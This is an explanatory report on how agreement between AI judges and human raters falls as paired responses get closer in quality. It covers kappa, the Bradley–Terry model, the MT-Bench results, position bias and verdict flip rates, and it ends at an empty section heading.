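# How AI judges' agreement with human raters changes as responses become harder to tell apart

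## What agreement between an AI judge and human raters measures

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of language models. It receives a question, one or more responses and grading instructions. It then either picks the better of two responses, or calls a tie, or gives a single response a score, such as seven out of ten. Researchers began using AI judges widely in 2023 because human graders are slow and expensive, and because much of what a chatbot writes has no single correct answer that a simple program could check.

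Researchers usually test an AI judge by giving human raters the same comparisons and measuring how often the verdicts match. Agreement is high when one response is clearly better, and it falls as the two responses get closer in quality. Some of that drop can come from the judge's mistakes, but some would occur with any judge, however good. Separating the two requires being careful about what agreement measures.

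The verdicts have three main uses. In evaluation, they rank competing systems. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made this use popular with its finding that OpenAI's GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. In training, a developer has the judge choose between two sampled responses to a prompt, then uses the choice as a preference label to train a model towards the kind of response that won. In selection, known as best-of-n, a system writes several responses to one prompt and keeps the one the judge rates highest.

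A reward model does a job closely related to an AI judge's, mostly in training and selection. It gives each response a single score without an explanation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard construction, which adds a small layer to a language model to turn its internal state at the end of a response into that score. The reward model is trained on pairs of responses in which somebody preferred one to the other, and it learns to score the preferred response higher. It then stands in for human raters while another language model learns from its scores.

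### Verdicts on pairs and scores for single responses

An AI judge can work in two formats. In a pairwise comparison, it compares two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one response, often out of ten. Either format can include a reference answer, a known or independently written solution that the judge can consult while grading.

Pairwise comparison is more sensitive than single scoring, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so six systems make 15 pairs and sixty make 1,770. Single scoring needs only one call per response, but it is coarser. If two good responses both earn an eight, the scores don't show any difference between them. Zheng and colleagues warned of this, and added that absolute scores are likely to change more than pairwise results when the judge model is replaced. Researchers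 can compute agreement with human choices in both formats, because two single scores convert easily into a pairwise verdict (the higher score wins, and equal scores make a tie).

In pairwise comparisons, many AI judges tend to favour either the first or the second response because of its position, which is known as position bias. A common remedy is to run the judge twice on each pair, swapping the order the second time, and to accept a win only if the same response wins both times. Zheng and colleagues count an inconsistent result as a tie. They also mention assigning positions at random, which takes less computation. The bias then cancels out in an average over many pairs, but it can still affect individual verdicts.

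Order swapping, where a judge compares each pair of responses in both orders, changes which pairs an agreement figure covers. When the verdict flips with the order, the two responses are usually similar in quality. Researchers count these flipped verdicts as ties, and if they then drop the ties, they exclude many of the closest pairs.

### Agreement rate, chance level and Cohen's kappa

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which the judge and a human rater give the same verdict. When several people have rated each pair, Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that the judge and a randomly chosen rater agree on a randomly chosen question. They define agreement among humans the same way, using two different raters.

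A judge can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with one another, merely by voting with the majority. In their example, three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human agreement on that question is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is two thirds.

An agreement rate also needs to be compared with the chance level, the rate that guessing would reach. A judge that guesses evenly between two verdicts agrees with a rater half the time. If a tie is a third possible verdict, such a judge agrees 33% of the time. An agreement rate of 60% is therefore weak when ties are excluded and fairly good when they are included, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were handled.

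Guessing evenly is not the only cheap strategy. Suppose human raters mark 90% of responses "acceptable". A judge that answers "acceptable" every time has an agreement rate of 90% and has told nobody anything. Cohen's kappa is a correction for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is estimated by multiplying, for each possible verdict, the share of items that received it from the judge by the share that received it from the human, then adding up the products. Kappa is 0 when the two raters agree no more often than those shares predict, and 1 when they always agree. The judge that always answers "acceptable" gets 0. If judge and human each use two verdicts equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and an agreement rate of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70. If each answers "acceptable" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82%, and the same 85% gives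 a kappa of only 0.17. The estimate of chance agreement is the method's weak point. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* notes that Cohen's estimate has been criticized and that Gwet's alternative has become more popular.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, includes a small validation exercise. Six annotators each decided whether 30 model responses broke a particular rule, and an AI judge answered the same yes-or-no questions. The judge and humans agreed 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, while pairs of humans agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Both results imply a chance level of about 54%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, still places the judge's agreement with humans slightly below humans' agreement with each other.

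Ties can make raw agreement and kappa hard to compare. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human votes on the responses. They found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, and that "85% agreement" corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance correction, but 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 at a chance level of one half, and 0.78 at one third. (They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but when both raters have the same mix of verdicts, an even mix gives the lowest chance agreement possible.) Their raw figure leaves out the pairs that humans called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. At a chance level of one third, a judge that matches humans on two thirds of all verdicts, ties included, would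 have a kappa of 0.5, which is close to what they report. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from pairs on which people saw little difference, which are the pairs most relevant to this report.

For single scores, researchers often report a correlation as well. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses both correlation and kappa, because correlation only captures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. A judge that marks everything exactly one point too high correlates perfectly with people but never gives the same score. The study computes kappa between the judge and each of three human annotators, then compares the average with the 0.801 that the humans reach among themselves.

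### How much agreement the quality gap allows

None of these measures takes account of how far apart the two responses were. For that one needs a model of how raters behave on easy and close comparisons, and the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response a hidden quality score. If d is the quality gap, the score of response A minus the score of response B, then

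P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

If the two scores are equal, the probability that a rater prefers A is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of A, and each further unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7 again. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. In the model, each preference is a noisy reflection of the underlying qualities. The model predicts that raters will sometimes pick B when A is better, so a rater who does this isn't necessarily careless.

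Most reward models use the same formula. Lambert explains that training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded preference, with the reward model's scores in place of the hidden ones. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies the textbook, lists what the formula leaves out. People's preferences change over time, depend on framing, are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and have several dimensions that a single score combines.

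Now take two raters who both follow the model and who decide independently. Let A be the better response and let p be the probability that one rater prefers it. Both pick A with probability p × p. Both pick B with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Those are the only two ways to agree, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

At d = 1, p is 0.73, and agreement is 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. Two people who properly applied identical standards would therefore disagree on about four pairs in ten.

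A judge can do better than that by being less noisy. Suppose it picks the better response with probability q. Its agreement with a human rater is then qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which rises with q as long as p is above one half. Agreement peaks at p when q = 1 and the judge always picks the better response. No judge whose verdicts are independent of the rater's noise can exceed p, because the rater picks the worse response in a fraction 1 − p of cases.

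| Quality gap d | p: chance that a rater prefers the better response, and ceiling for any judge | Agreement of two Bradley–Terry raters | Their kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 52% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 98% | 96% | 0.93 |

(The kappas assume that the better response is equally often first and second, so that chance agreement is 50%.)

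So agreement drops from 96% to 52% even though the raters haven't changed. A study that reports such a drop for an AI judge hasn't yet shown that the judge is defective. It would have to show that the judge's agreement is lower than the gap between the responses allows, which requires either an estimate of that gap or a measurement of how often humans agree with each other on the same pairs. Kappa doesn't help, because it corrects for the agreement expected from blind guessing but doesn't correct for the raters' noise, so it falls along with the raw rate.

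Good and bad judges also have similar agreement rates near the bottom of the table. At d = 0.4, a judge that guesses at random agrees with a rater 50% of the time, and a perfect judge agrees 60% of the time. With a hundred comparisons, the margin of error is about ten points either way, as large as the difference between those two judges. Brocai and Becker (2026) make the same point in terms of evidence in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the logarithm of its probability by exactly the size of the gap, d. An unexpected verdict at d = 0.4 is therefore a tenth as much evidence of a bad judge, on this logarithmic scale, as one at d = 4.

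Measured agreement also depends on which human label the judge is compared with. Many studies pool several ratings into one label and compare the judge with that. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) contrasts this practice with treating the judge as one more rater, paired with each human in turn. Pooling cancels some of the human noise. At d = 1, a judge exactly as noisy as a person agrees with one person 61% of the time and with the majority of three people 65% of the time. Two people also agree with each other 61% of the time, so comparing the judge's 65% with that figure makes it look better than a human, even though it is equally noisy.

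This arithmetic explains part of the decline without any fault in the judge, but it doesn't show that the judge is unbiased. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the judge and humans as responding to the same hidden quality, except that the judge's score can also shift with features such as length or tone. Suppose a judge adds half a unit in favour of the longer response. At d = 4 this hardly matters, since the judge picks the better response at least 97% of the time whichever response is longer. At d = 0.4 it picks the better response 71% of the time if that response is the longer one and 48% of the time if it is the shorter one. Averaged over both cases, its agreement with a human is still about 52%, the same as for an unbiased judge. On close pairs, an agreement rate therefore can't distinguish harmless noise from a consistent bias, which is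 more worrying if the verdicts are used to train a model.

The framework in Maia Polo and colleagues also allows for ties. A rater declares a tie when their noisy impression of the gap falls between two cutoffs. If the cutoffs are half a unit on either side of zero, a rater declares a tie on 24% of pairs with no gap and on 2% of pairs with a gap of 4. Leaving ties out of an agreement rate therefore shifts the remaining pairs towards those with larger gaps. It also raises the chance level from 33% to 50%.

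### Averages over clear and close pairs

Most published agreement rates are averages over a whole test set, so they depend as much on the mix of pairs as on the judge. Suppose 70% of the pairs in a test are clear and the judge agrees with human raters on 95% of them, while the other 30% are close and it agrees on 55%. The overall rate is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 55, or 83%. The judge does only a little better than a coin flip on the close pairs, which can't be seen from the overall rate.

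If the mix is reversed, to 30% clear pairs and 70% close ones, the same judge agrees with human raters 67% of the time. Such differences in mix are common. A test set built from the outputs of strong and weak chatbots contains many clear pairs, while two responses sampled from a single well-trained model are often close. A developer who validates a judge on the first kind of data and then uses it on the second will often be relying on it for close pairs, where it agrees with human raters only 55% of the time.

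Whether 55% agreement on the close pairs is a bad result depends on the size of their gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two human raters would agree 55% of the time at a gap of about 0.65, and a perfect judge would agree with one of them 66% of the time. If the close pairs have gaps of about 0.65, the judge is as good as a human rater but worse than a perfect judge. If the gaps are nearer 2, the judge is poor. The 83% is compatible with either case.

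The same caution applies to comparisons between studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found kappas between AI judges and human annotators ranging from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies, with a median of 0.78. Some of that spread may come from differences in the quality of the judges and some from how many borderline cases each study included, but the kappas alone can't separate the two.

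### Near ties and hard pairs

So far, "close" has meant that raters see little difference in quality. Human votes also split, and judges also do badly, in a second situation that calls for a different response.

A near tie is a pair of responses with little real difference in quality. Suppose a user asks for a subject line for an email about a colleague's farewell lunch. One response is "Lunch for Priya on Thursday" and the other is "Join us on Thursday to say goodbye to Priya". Eleven of twenty people prefer the second, but in another group of twenty it might be nine. The human label here is mostly noise, so a judge that disagrees with it has made no identifiable mistake. A stronger judge would not help much, because there is little difference to detect.

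A hard pair has one correct response and one wrong one, and the difference is difficult to see. Suppose the question is how many times in 24 hours the hands of a clock stand at right angles. One response explains smoothly that it happens twice an hour and gives 48. The other correctly gives 44, explaining that the minute hand laps the hour hand only 22 times in 24 hours, with two right angles per lap. Only eleven out of twenty raters might well choose the second response, because 48 sounds right and few will work through the problem.

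Votes alone would not distinguish these two pairs. Both split 11 to 9, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes gives a score gap of 0.2 for each, even though one answer to the clock question is correct and the other is wrong. Telling the pairs apart requires a check from outside the vote, such as a proof, a test that runs the code, or a review by an expert with enough time.

Agreement with human raters is the wrong measure for the clock question. A judge that always identifies the correct response would agree with these raters 55% of the time, and one that guesses would agree 50% of the time, so agreement barely distinguishes them. If most raters choose the wrong answer, the worse judge can score higher. With only eight of the twenty choosing 44, the perfect judge would agree with 40% of them, and a judge misled by the same smooth explanation would agree with 60%. For pairs like this,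 researchers compare the verdict with the known answer and report accuracy, which is 50% by chance when the judge must choose one of the two. An accuracy near 50% means that there was a right answer and the judge could not find it, which an agreement rate near 50% on the two subject lines does not show.

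## The 2023 MT-Bench study: agreement at small and large gaps between models

The study that made AI judges popular also contains the first well-known measurement of how their agreement with people depends on the gap between the models being compared. Zheng and colleagues wrote a set of 80 questions for it, called MT-Bench, with ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

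Six models answered the questions: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude v1, and the smaller Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The researchers recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, who each compared pairs of anonymous answers on at least 20 questions and together cast about 3,000 votes. Raters voted on the first turn and then on the second. They could skip up to five questions and consult a reference solution for some of the maths and reasoning questions. The instructions asked them to use the tie button sparingly, which encouraged them to pick a winner even when they saw little difference. The votes for a winner therefore include some near ties.

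GPT-4 judged the same pairs. When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the website showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters considered the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some may just have deferred to a fluent explanation, but raters seem not to have held strong preferences in a good share of the disagreements.

The second set of votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 single-turn votes on nine models, cast from 2,114 IP addresses. These raters wrote their own questions, so they knew what they wanted. But each conversation has only one vote, so the Arena data doesn't measure how often people agree with each other.

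### Agreement with and without ties

Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement in two ways. The first includes ties, and counts a pair as a tie if GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. The second includes only comparisons where GPT-4 and the human rater both picked a winner.

| Who is compared | Ties included (chance level 33%) | Ties excluded (chance level 50%) |
|---|---|---|
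| GPT-4 and a human, MT-Bench first turn | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 |
| Two humans, MT-Bench first turn | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
| GPT-4 and a human, MT-Bench second turn | 66% of 1,325 | 85% of 864 |
| Two humans, MT-Bench second turn | 67% of 707 | 82% of 474 |
| GPT-4 and a human, Chatbot Arena | 64% of 3,066 | 87% of 1,944 |

The widely quoted "over 80%" comes from the right-hand column, which leaves out ties. On the first turn, this removes 484 of the 1,343 comparisons, or 36%. Based on the percentages, GPT-4 and the human agreed on about 886 comparisons with ties included and about 730 without, so both called a tie on about 156 of those removed. On the other 328 or so, one named a winner and the other didn't.

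That leaves about 129 comparisons, just under 10% of the total, on which GPT-4 and the human picked opposite winners. In about seven in ten of their disagreements, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Two human raters show much the same pattern. They picked opposite winners on about 13% of first-turn comparisons, and in about two thirds of their disagreements, one rater called a tie.

The 85% agreement rate covers pairs on which both the AI judge and the human rater saw a difference. Ties and order-dependent verdicts are most common on close answers, so the rate doesn't predict how often the two would agree on a set of close pairs.

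Dropping ties also makes weak judges look better. On the Arena votes, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with humans 54% and 53% of the time with ties included, about ten points below GPT-4. Without ties they reached 83% and 84%, only three or four points below it. But the figures without ties cover 1,567 and 1,475 comparisons, against 1,944 for GPT-4. The two weaker judges were less consistent when the order of the responses changed, so more of their verdicts counted as ties, and the remaining pairs were probably easier. Zheng and colleagues also trained Vicuna-13B as a judge on 20,000 Arena votes. It agreed with humans 57% of the time with ties and 85.5% without, and the second figure is close to GPT-4's.

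The same thing happens when GPT-4 scores each answer separately. On the first turn of MT-Bench, its agreement with humans is 60% when ties are included, compared with 66% for pairwise comparison, because two close answers often get the same score. When ties are excluded, agreement is 85% for both methods.

GPT-4 agreed with human raters more often than they agreed with each other, 85% of the time against 81%. The lead is small for samples of this size, with margins of error of about 2.5 points on the first figure and 3.5 on the second. With ties included, it disappears on the second turn, where GPT-4's agreement with humans is 66% and agreement between humans is 67%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lead to GPT-4 siding with the majority of raters.

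The study's ceiling for comparison is how often the raters' majority vote agrees with an individual rater, which is 90% on the first turn without ties and 81% with ties. GPT-4 falls 5 points short without ties and 15 points short with them. This ceiling is too high because the majority includes the vote of the rater it is being compared with. If three people each toss a coin, the majority matches a randomly chosen one of them 75% of the time, while an outside judge matches that person only 50% of the time. The inflation is worst on near ties, where votes are closest to random.

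### Agreement and the difference in win rates

Zheng and colleagues then grouped the non-tied votes by pair of models, such as GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B. For each pair, they plotted the rate of agreement between GPT-4 and humans against the difference between the two models' win rates. Agreement rises from 70% for the most evenly matched pairs to nearly 100% for the pairs with the largest difference.

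AI judges and people agree most when the gap between models is large, because the better answer is easier to pick out. LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, was asked for three examples of how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life and gave three variations on "increasing the money supply". Vicuna-13B wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. Almost any AI judge or person would pick Vicuna-13B's answer.

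The low end is harder to interpret, mainly because the horizontal axis measures the gap between two models, not between two particular answers. If one model writes better poems, another writes better code, and each wins half the time, their win-rate difference is zero even though every comparison between them might be clear. In practice, evenly matched models will produce some clear comparisons and some close ones, so agreement on the close ones could be much lower than the lowest point on the plot.

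Win rates can make the gap between two models look smaller than it is. In maths, GPT-4's average win rate against the other models was 66% and GPT-3.5's was 64%. In coding, they were 56% and 55%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the similar rates to both models failing some of the hard questions, and report that GPT-4 was still significantly better when the two were compared directly.

The plot leaves out ties, which include verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was swapped. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.8% of questions when it compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude. The plot therefore omits about a third of the comparisons for the close pair and almost none for the distant one. Including them would probably make the decline steeper.

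The models of 2023 also differed widely in quality. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 as judge scored itself 8.99, GPT-3.5 7.94, Vicuna-13B 6.39, Alpaca-13B 4.53 and LLaMA-13B 2.61. A comparison between two versions of one chatbot today would fall at the left edge of the plot, where the study has the fewest useful comparisons. Six models make only 15 pairs. If the 859 first-turn votes were spread evenly over them, each point would rest on about 57 votes, and a point at 70% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The overall trend is believable because it runs across all the pairs, but the exact agreement rate for the closest pairs is uncertain.

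The plot also doesn't show how often two humans agreed with each other on the same pairs of models, so readers can't tell how much of the drop from nearly 100% to 70% comes from GPT-4's mistakes.

Nor does the study separate near ties from hard pairs. Thirty of the 80 questions are about maths, coding or reasoning, where an answer can be plainly wrong, but the agreement figures treat a human vote as the standard for all of them. (A small separate test, on ten maths questions, did check GPT-4 against correct answers and found it often misled by wrong ones.)

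### Later analyses of the MT-Bench votes

Zheng and colleagues released their votes, and other researchers have since used them to test whether agreement is still high after correcting for chance. In the largest reanalysis, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks, including 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench. They warn that "85% agreement" corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, which is much less damning than it sounds when compared with the humans' own kappa.

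With ties included, humans in the 2023 study agreed with each other 63% of the time on the first turn, which gives a rough kappa of 0.45, against 0.49 for GPT-4. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured human agreement directly on 120 MT-Bench comparisons rated by three experts. The experts agreed 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49 (Fleiss's version, which allows for more than two raters). The 21 judges in the larger study range from 0.38 to 0.51. The samples differ, so small differences between these figures mean little, but people reach a kappa of about 0.48 with each other on this material.

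Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, report a less favourable result for the judges. On the 761 MT-Bench comparisons with at least two human ratings, humans matched the majority human vote 83% of the time and GPT-4 matched it 67% of the time. These figures are almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues got when they compared individual raters, and then GPT-4, with the human majority, ties included. The match suggests that here too the human raters' own votes were part of the majority. If so, much of the humans' 16-point lead is an artefact.

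Haldar and Hockenmaier also report Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, weighted so that when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner, it counts as a smaller disagreement than when they pick opposite winners. Humans score 0.48 with each other, GPT-4 scores 0.40 with humans, and Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, scores 0.43 with humans. Humans still agree with each other more than either model agrees with them, but the gap is much smaller than on the previous measure.

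Calderon and colleagues also tested whether a judge could replace a human rater. Their procedure sets aside one rater at a time and counts how often the judge matches the remaining raters at least as well as that rater does. It then counts how often the rater matches them at least as well as the judge does. Because a judge is cheaper than an expert, its percentage may be lower than the expert's, but the data must show with statistical confidence that the gap is less than 20 percentage points. The judge passes if it meets this standard against at least half of the raters.

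All six judges failed Calderon and colleagues' test on MT-Bench, and none met the threshold against any of the three experts. The best judge, GPT-4o, did at least as well as the left-out expert on 77% of items. MT-Bench was the only one of the ten datasets on which no judge passed with any of the prompting methods they tried. This is evidence against treating a judge as a direct replacement for an expert, but it is limited because each comparison had only about two ratings on average, so there was often only one other vote to match. Calderon and colleagues also caution that judges are less likely to pass when human raters disagree a lot.

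OpenAI's newer models predict the MT-Bench votes barely better than its older ones, which suggests that weak judges are not the main cause of the missing agreement. In the data from Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2024 and March 2026, have kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, where the label records which answer is correct, the same models improved much more, scoring 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. The models' step-by-step reasoning was switched off where possible, so the newer ones may not have been at their best. Noise in the human votes would keep MT-Bench agreement flat while JudgeBench scores rose, and so would a difference in taste between the judges and the raters that all three models share.

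## Repeating and reordering the same comparison

Human votes on close pairs are noisy, so when a judge disagrees with them, it is hard to tell whether the judge is wrong. Researchers can also test the judge without human votes by running it twice on the same pair, either with exactly the same prompt or with the order of the responses swapped. If the verdict changes, something other than the quality of the responses decided at least one of the two verdicts.

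### Two answers from one model

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues built pairs of very similar responses by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, with enough randomness that the answers differed. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
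| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

(The missing few per cent are outputs in the wrong format.)

These figures come from older judges comparing near-identical answers, so they are a poor guide to today's judges or to ordinary pairs. The researchers point out that even people would sometimes have struggled to tell the answers apart. But the judges could call a tie, so they could have given a consistent verdict on every pair.

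When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, and most of its remaining bias moved to the second answer. Part of its original bias was apparently towards the label "Assistant A".

The judges always called a tie when the two answers were identical. This is an easy test, since a judge only has to detect that the texts match, and passing it didn't predict how the judges would behave on answers that were merely similar.

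### Running the same comparison again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. The pairs were deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A pair's flip rate is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the most common one.

The mean flip rates were 13.3% and 13.9%, but the medians were 4% and 6%. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 10. Each model had a flip rate above 20% on 8 pairs. Few pairs therefore had flip rates near the mean. The highest flip rate was 56%, on a pair where the most common verdict came up in only 22 of 50 runs. A rate above 50% is possible because a tie counts as a third verdict.

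Each judge also scored every response separately, 50 times. The average scores within a pair differed by just 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet the judges regularly named winners. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging can amplify differences that are weak or don't exist. That may be true of the pairs with high flip rates. But when a judge names the same winner 50 times out of 50, the choice has some stable cause. It could be a small real difference that a ten-point scale is too coarse to register, or it could be a bias, and repeating the comparison doesn't show which.

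According to the study, the order of the responses was random in each run, so some of the flips may have been caused by the order rather than by chance. The finding that GPT-4o-mini favours the first response (on 72% of pairs) is also uncertain, because response A always came from GPT-4o-mini itself and the judge may have been favouring its own writing.

The mean flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9% when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples its words, was set to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran newer judges ten times on each comparison, at temperature zero and with the order fixed. The flip rate in this study is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts on which each model's answer is compared with a fixed reference model's. The rate was about 40% on the comparisons where Gemini's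 verdict changed at all, which implies that it changed on roughly one comparison in eight. On the same benchmark, the flip rate was about 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Ayyagari calls a comparison a close call when the judge's verdict on it changes. This interpretation is plausible, but the study has no separate measure of how close the answers were.

### Order effects and the quality gap

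In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the gap. They collected more than 150,000 judgments from 15 judges on MT-Bench and DevBench, a software-development benchmark. On MT-Bench, the judges compared each of 30 models with Vicuna-13B and had to pick a winner.

They first checked that the judges were repeatable, by running a sample of comparisons three times at temperature 1. These are some of the MT-Bench results:

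| Judge | Runs giving the most common verdict | Same winner after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 89% | 57% |

A judge that chose at random would score 75% in the first column and 50% in the second. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the same answer every time on the repeated sample but changed its verdict on a third of pairs when the order of the responses was reversed, so chance can't explain those changes.

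To measure the quality gap, Shi and colleagues start from a model's win rate against the baseline. A win in both orders counts as one, and a tie or a contradictory pair of verdicts counts as half. The gap is the distance between this win rate and 50%:

gap = |win rate − 0.5|

Consistency was lowest for models with win rates near 50% and rose as win rates moved towards 0% or 100%. This pattern held for each judge and on both benchmarks, though many individual data points didn't fit it. Response length was barely related to consistency.

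Some of this relationship is built into the measure. Suppose a judge is consistent on 60% of a model's pairs. The other 40% count as half a win each, so the win rate must lie between 20% and 80%, and the gap can't exceed 0.3 however good or bad the model is. Inconsistent verdicts therefore make even a large difference in quality look small. Human ratings of the answers would have given a cleaner test. The finding probably still holds, because GPT-4's near-perfect consistency on GPT-3.5 against LLaMA-13B supports it, and it is clear without GPT-4's verdicts which of those two models was better.

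The direction of the bias also changed with the task. GPT-4 very slightly favored the second response on MT-Bench and the first on DevBench. A correction estimated on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

### Newer judges

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, repeated the swap test on twelve judges, using 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Claude Sonnet 4 kept its verdict on 87.4% of comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 86.8% and GPT-5 on 83.2%. The figure was 70.9% for Llama 3.3 70B and 31.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that often failed to return a usable verdict.

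The stronger judges rarely switched from one winner to the other when the order of the responses was reversed. Gemini contradicted itself this way, by picking the same slot in both orders, on 3.3% of comparisons. Its other changes were mostly between a winner and a tie. GPT-5 picked the same slot in both orders on 7.1%, nearly always the second. These figures average over five criteria, including safety, on which the human annotators called a tie 95% of the time. A judge can easily be consistent on safety by calling a tie twice, so consistency may be lower on close pairs that do have a winner. The three leading judges date from 2025, and later models may do better.

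A judge with little average bias towards either slot can still give unstable verdicts. Qwen3-32B had almost no net preference, but it kept its verdict on only 68.1% of comparisons because it leaned towards the first slot on some and the second on others. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first slot's win rate on MT-Bench departed from 50%, and found departures ranging from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Opposite errors also cancel in this measure, so a small departure doesn't show that a judge's verdicts are stable.

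### A fixed bias and a shrinking gap

A small change to the Bradley–Terry formula accounts for most of these results. Let d be the lead of response A in quality, and let b be a fixed bias in its favour, because of its slot, its length or its style. Then

P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b)))

Suppose the bias is towards the first slot, with b = 0.5. When A moves to the second slot, the bias works against it and b becomes −0.5.

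| Quality gap | A picked when first | A picked when second |
|---|---|---|
| d = 2 | 92% | 82% |
| d = 0.2 | 67% | 43% |

The bias is the same size in both rows. It makes little difference to which response wins at d = 2, but at d = 0.2 it is larger than the gap between the responses, so the more likely verdict reverses when their order is swapped.

Real judges seem to be less noisy than the one in this example. For a judge with a tenth of the noise, d and b are both ten times as large. It picks A practically always on the clear pair. On the close pair, it picks A 99.9% of the time when A comes first and 5% when A comes second. Anyone who ran this judge repeatedly in only one order would think it was very reliable. Gemini 1.5 Flash behaved much like this.

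Repetition therefore reduces random error but not bias. For the close pair (d = 0.2) with no bias, one run picks the better response 55% of the time, a majority vote over 11 runs 63%, and a majority vote over 101 runs 84%. With the bias added and the better response placed second, extra runs make the wrong verdict more likely. One run picks the better response 43% of the time, a majority vote over 11 runs 31%, and a majority vote over 101 runs about 7%.

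Yagubyan estimates that a majority vote needs 11 runs, on average, to match the verdict of all 50 runs with 95% probability. That 50-run verdict is the judge's own, and it may reflect a consistent bias.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, fitted a model of this kind, with an extra term for ties, to judgments of article summaries. In the units used here, b was about −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative value means the judge favours the second slot. (Their figures are half as large, because their bias term counts double in the log-odds.) Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict with the order on 908 comparisons. It picked the second slot both times on 794 of these, and the first slot both times on one. The same judge almost never changed its verdict when Ayyagari repeated a comparison. The tasks were different, so the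 two results can't be combined into one profile, but they show why a low flip rate on its own is weak evidence of a good judge.

### What order swapping removes and what it leaves

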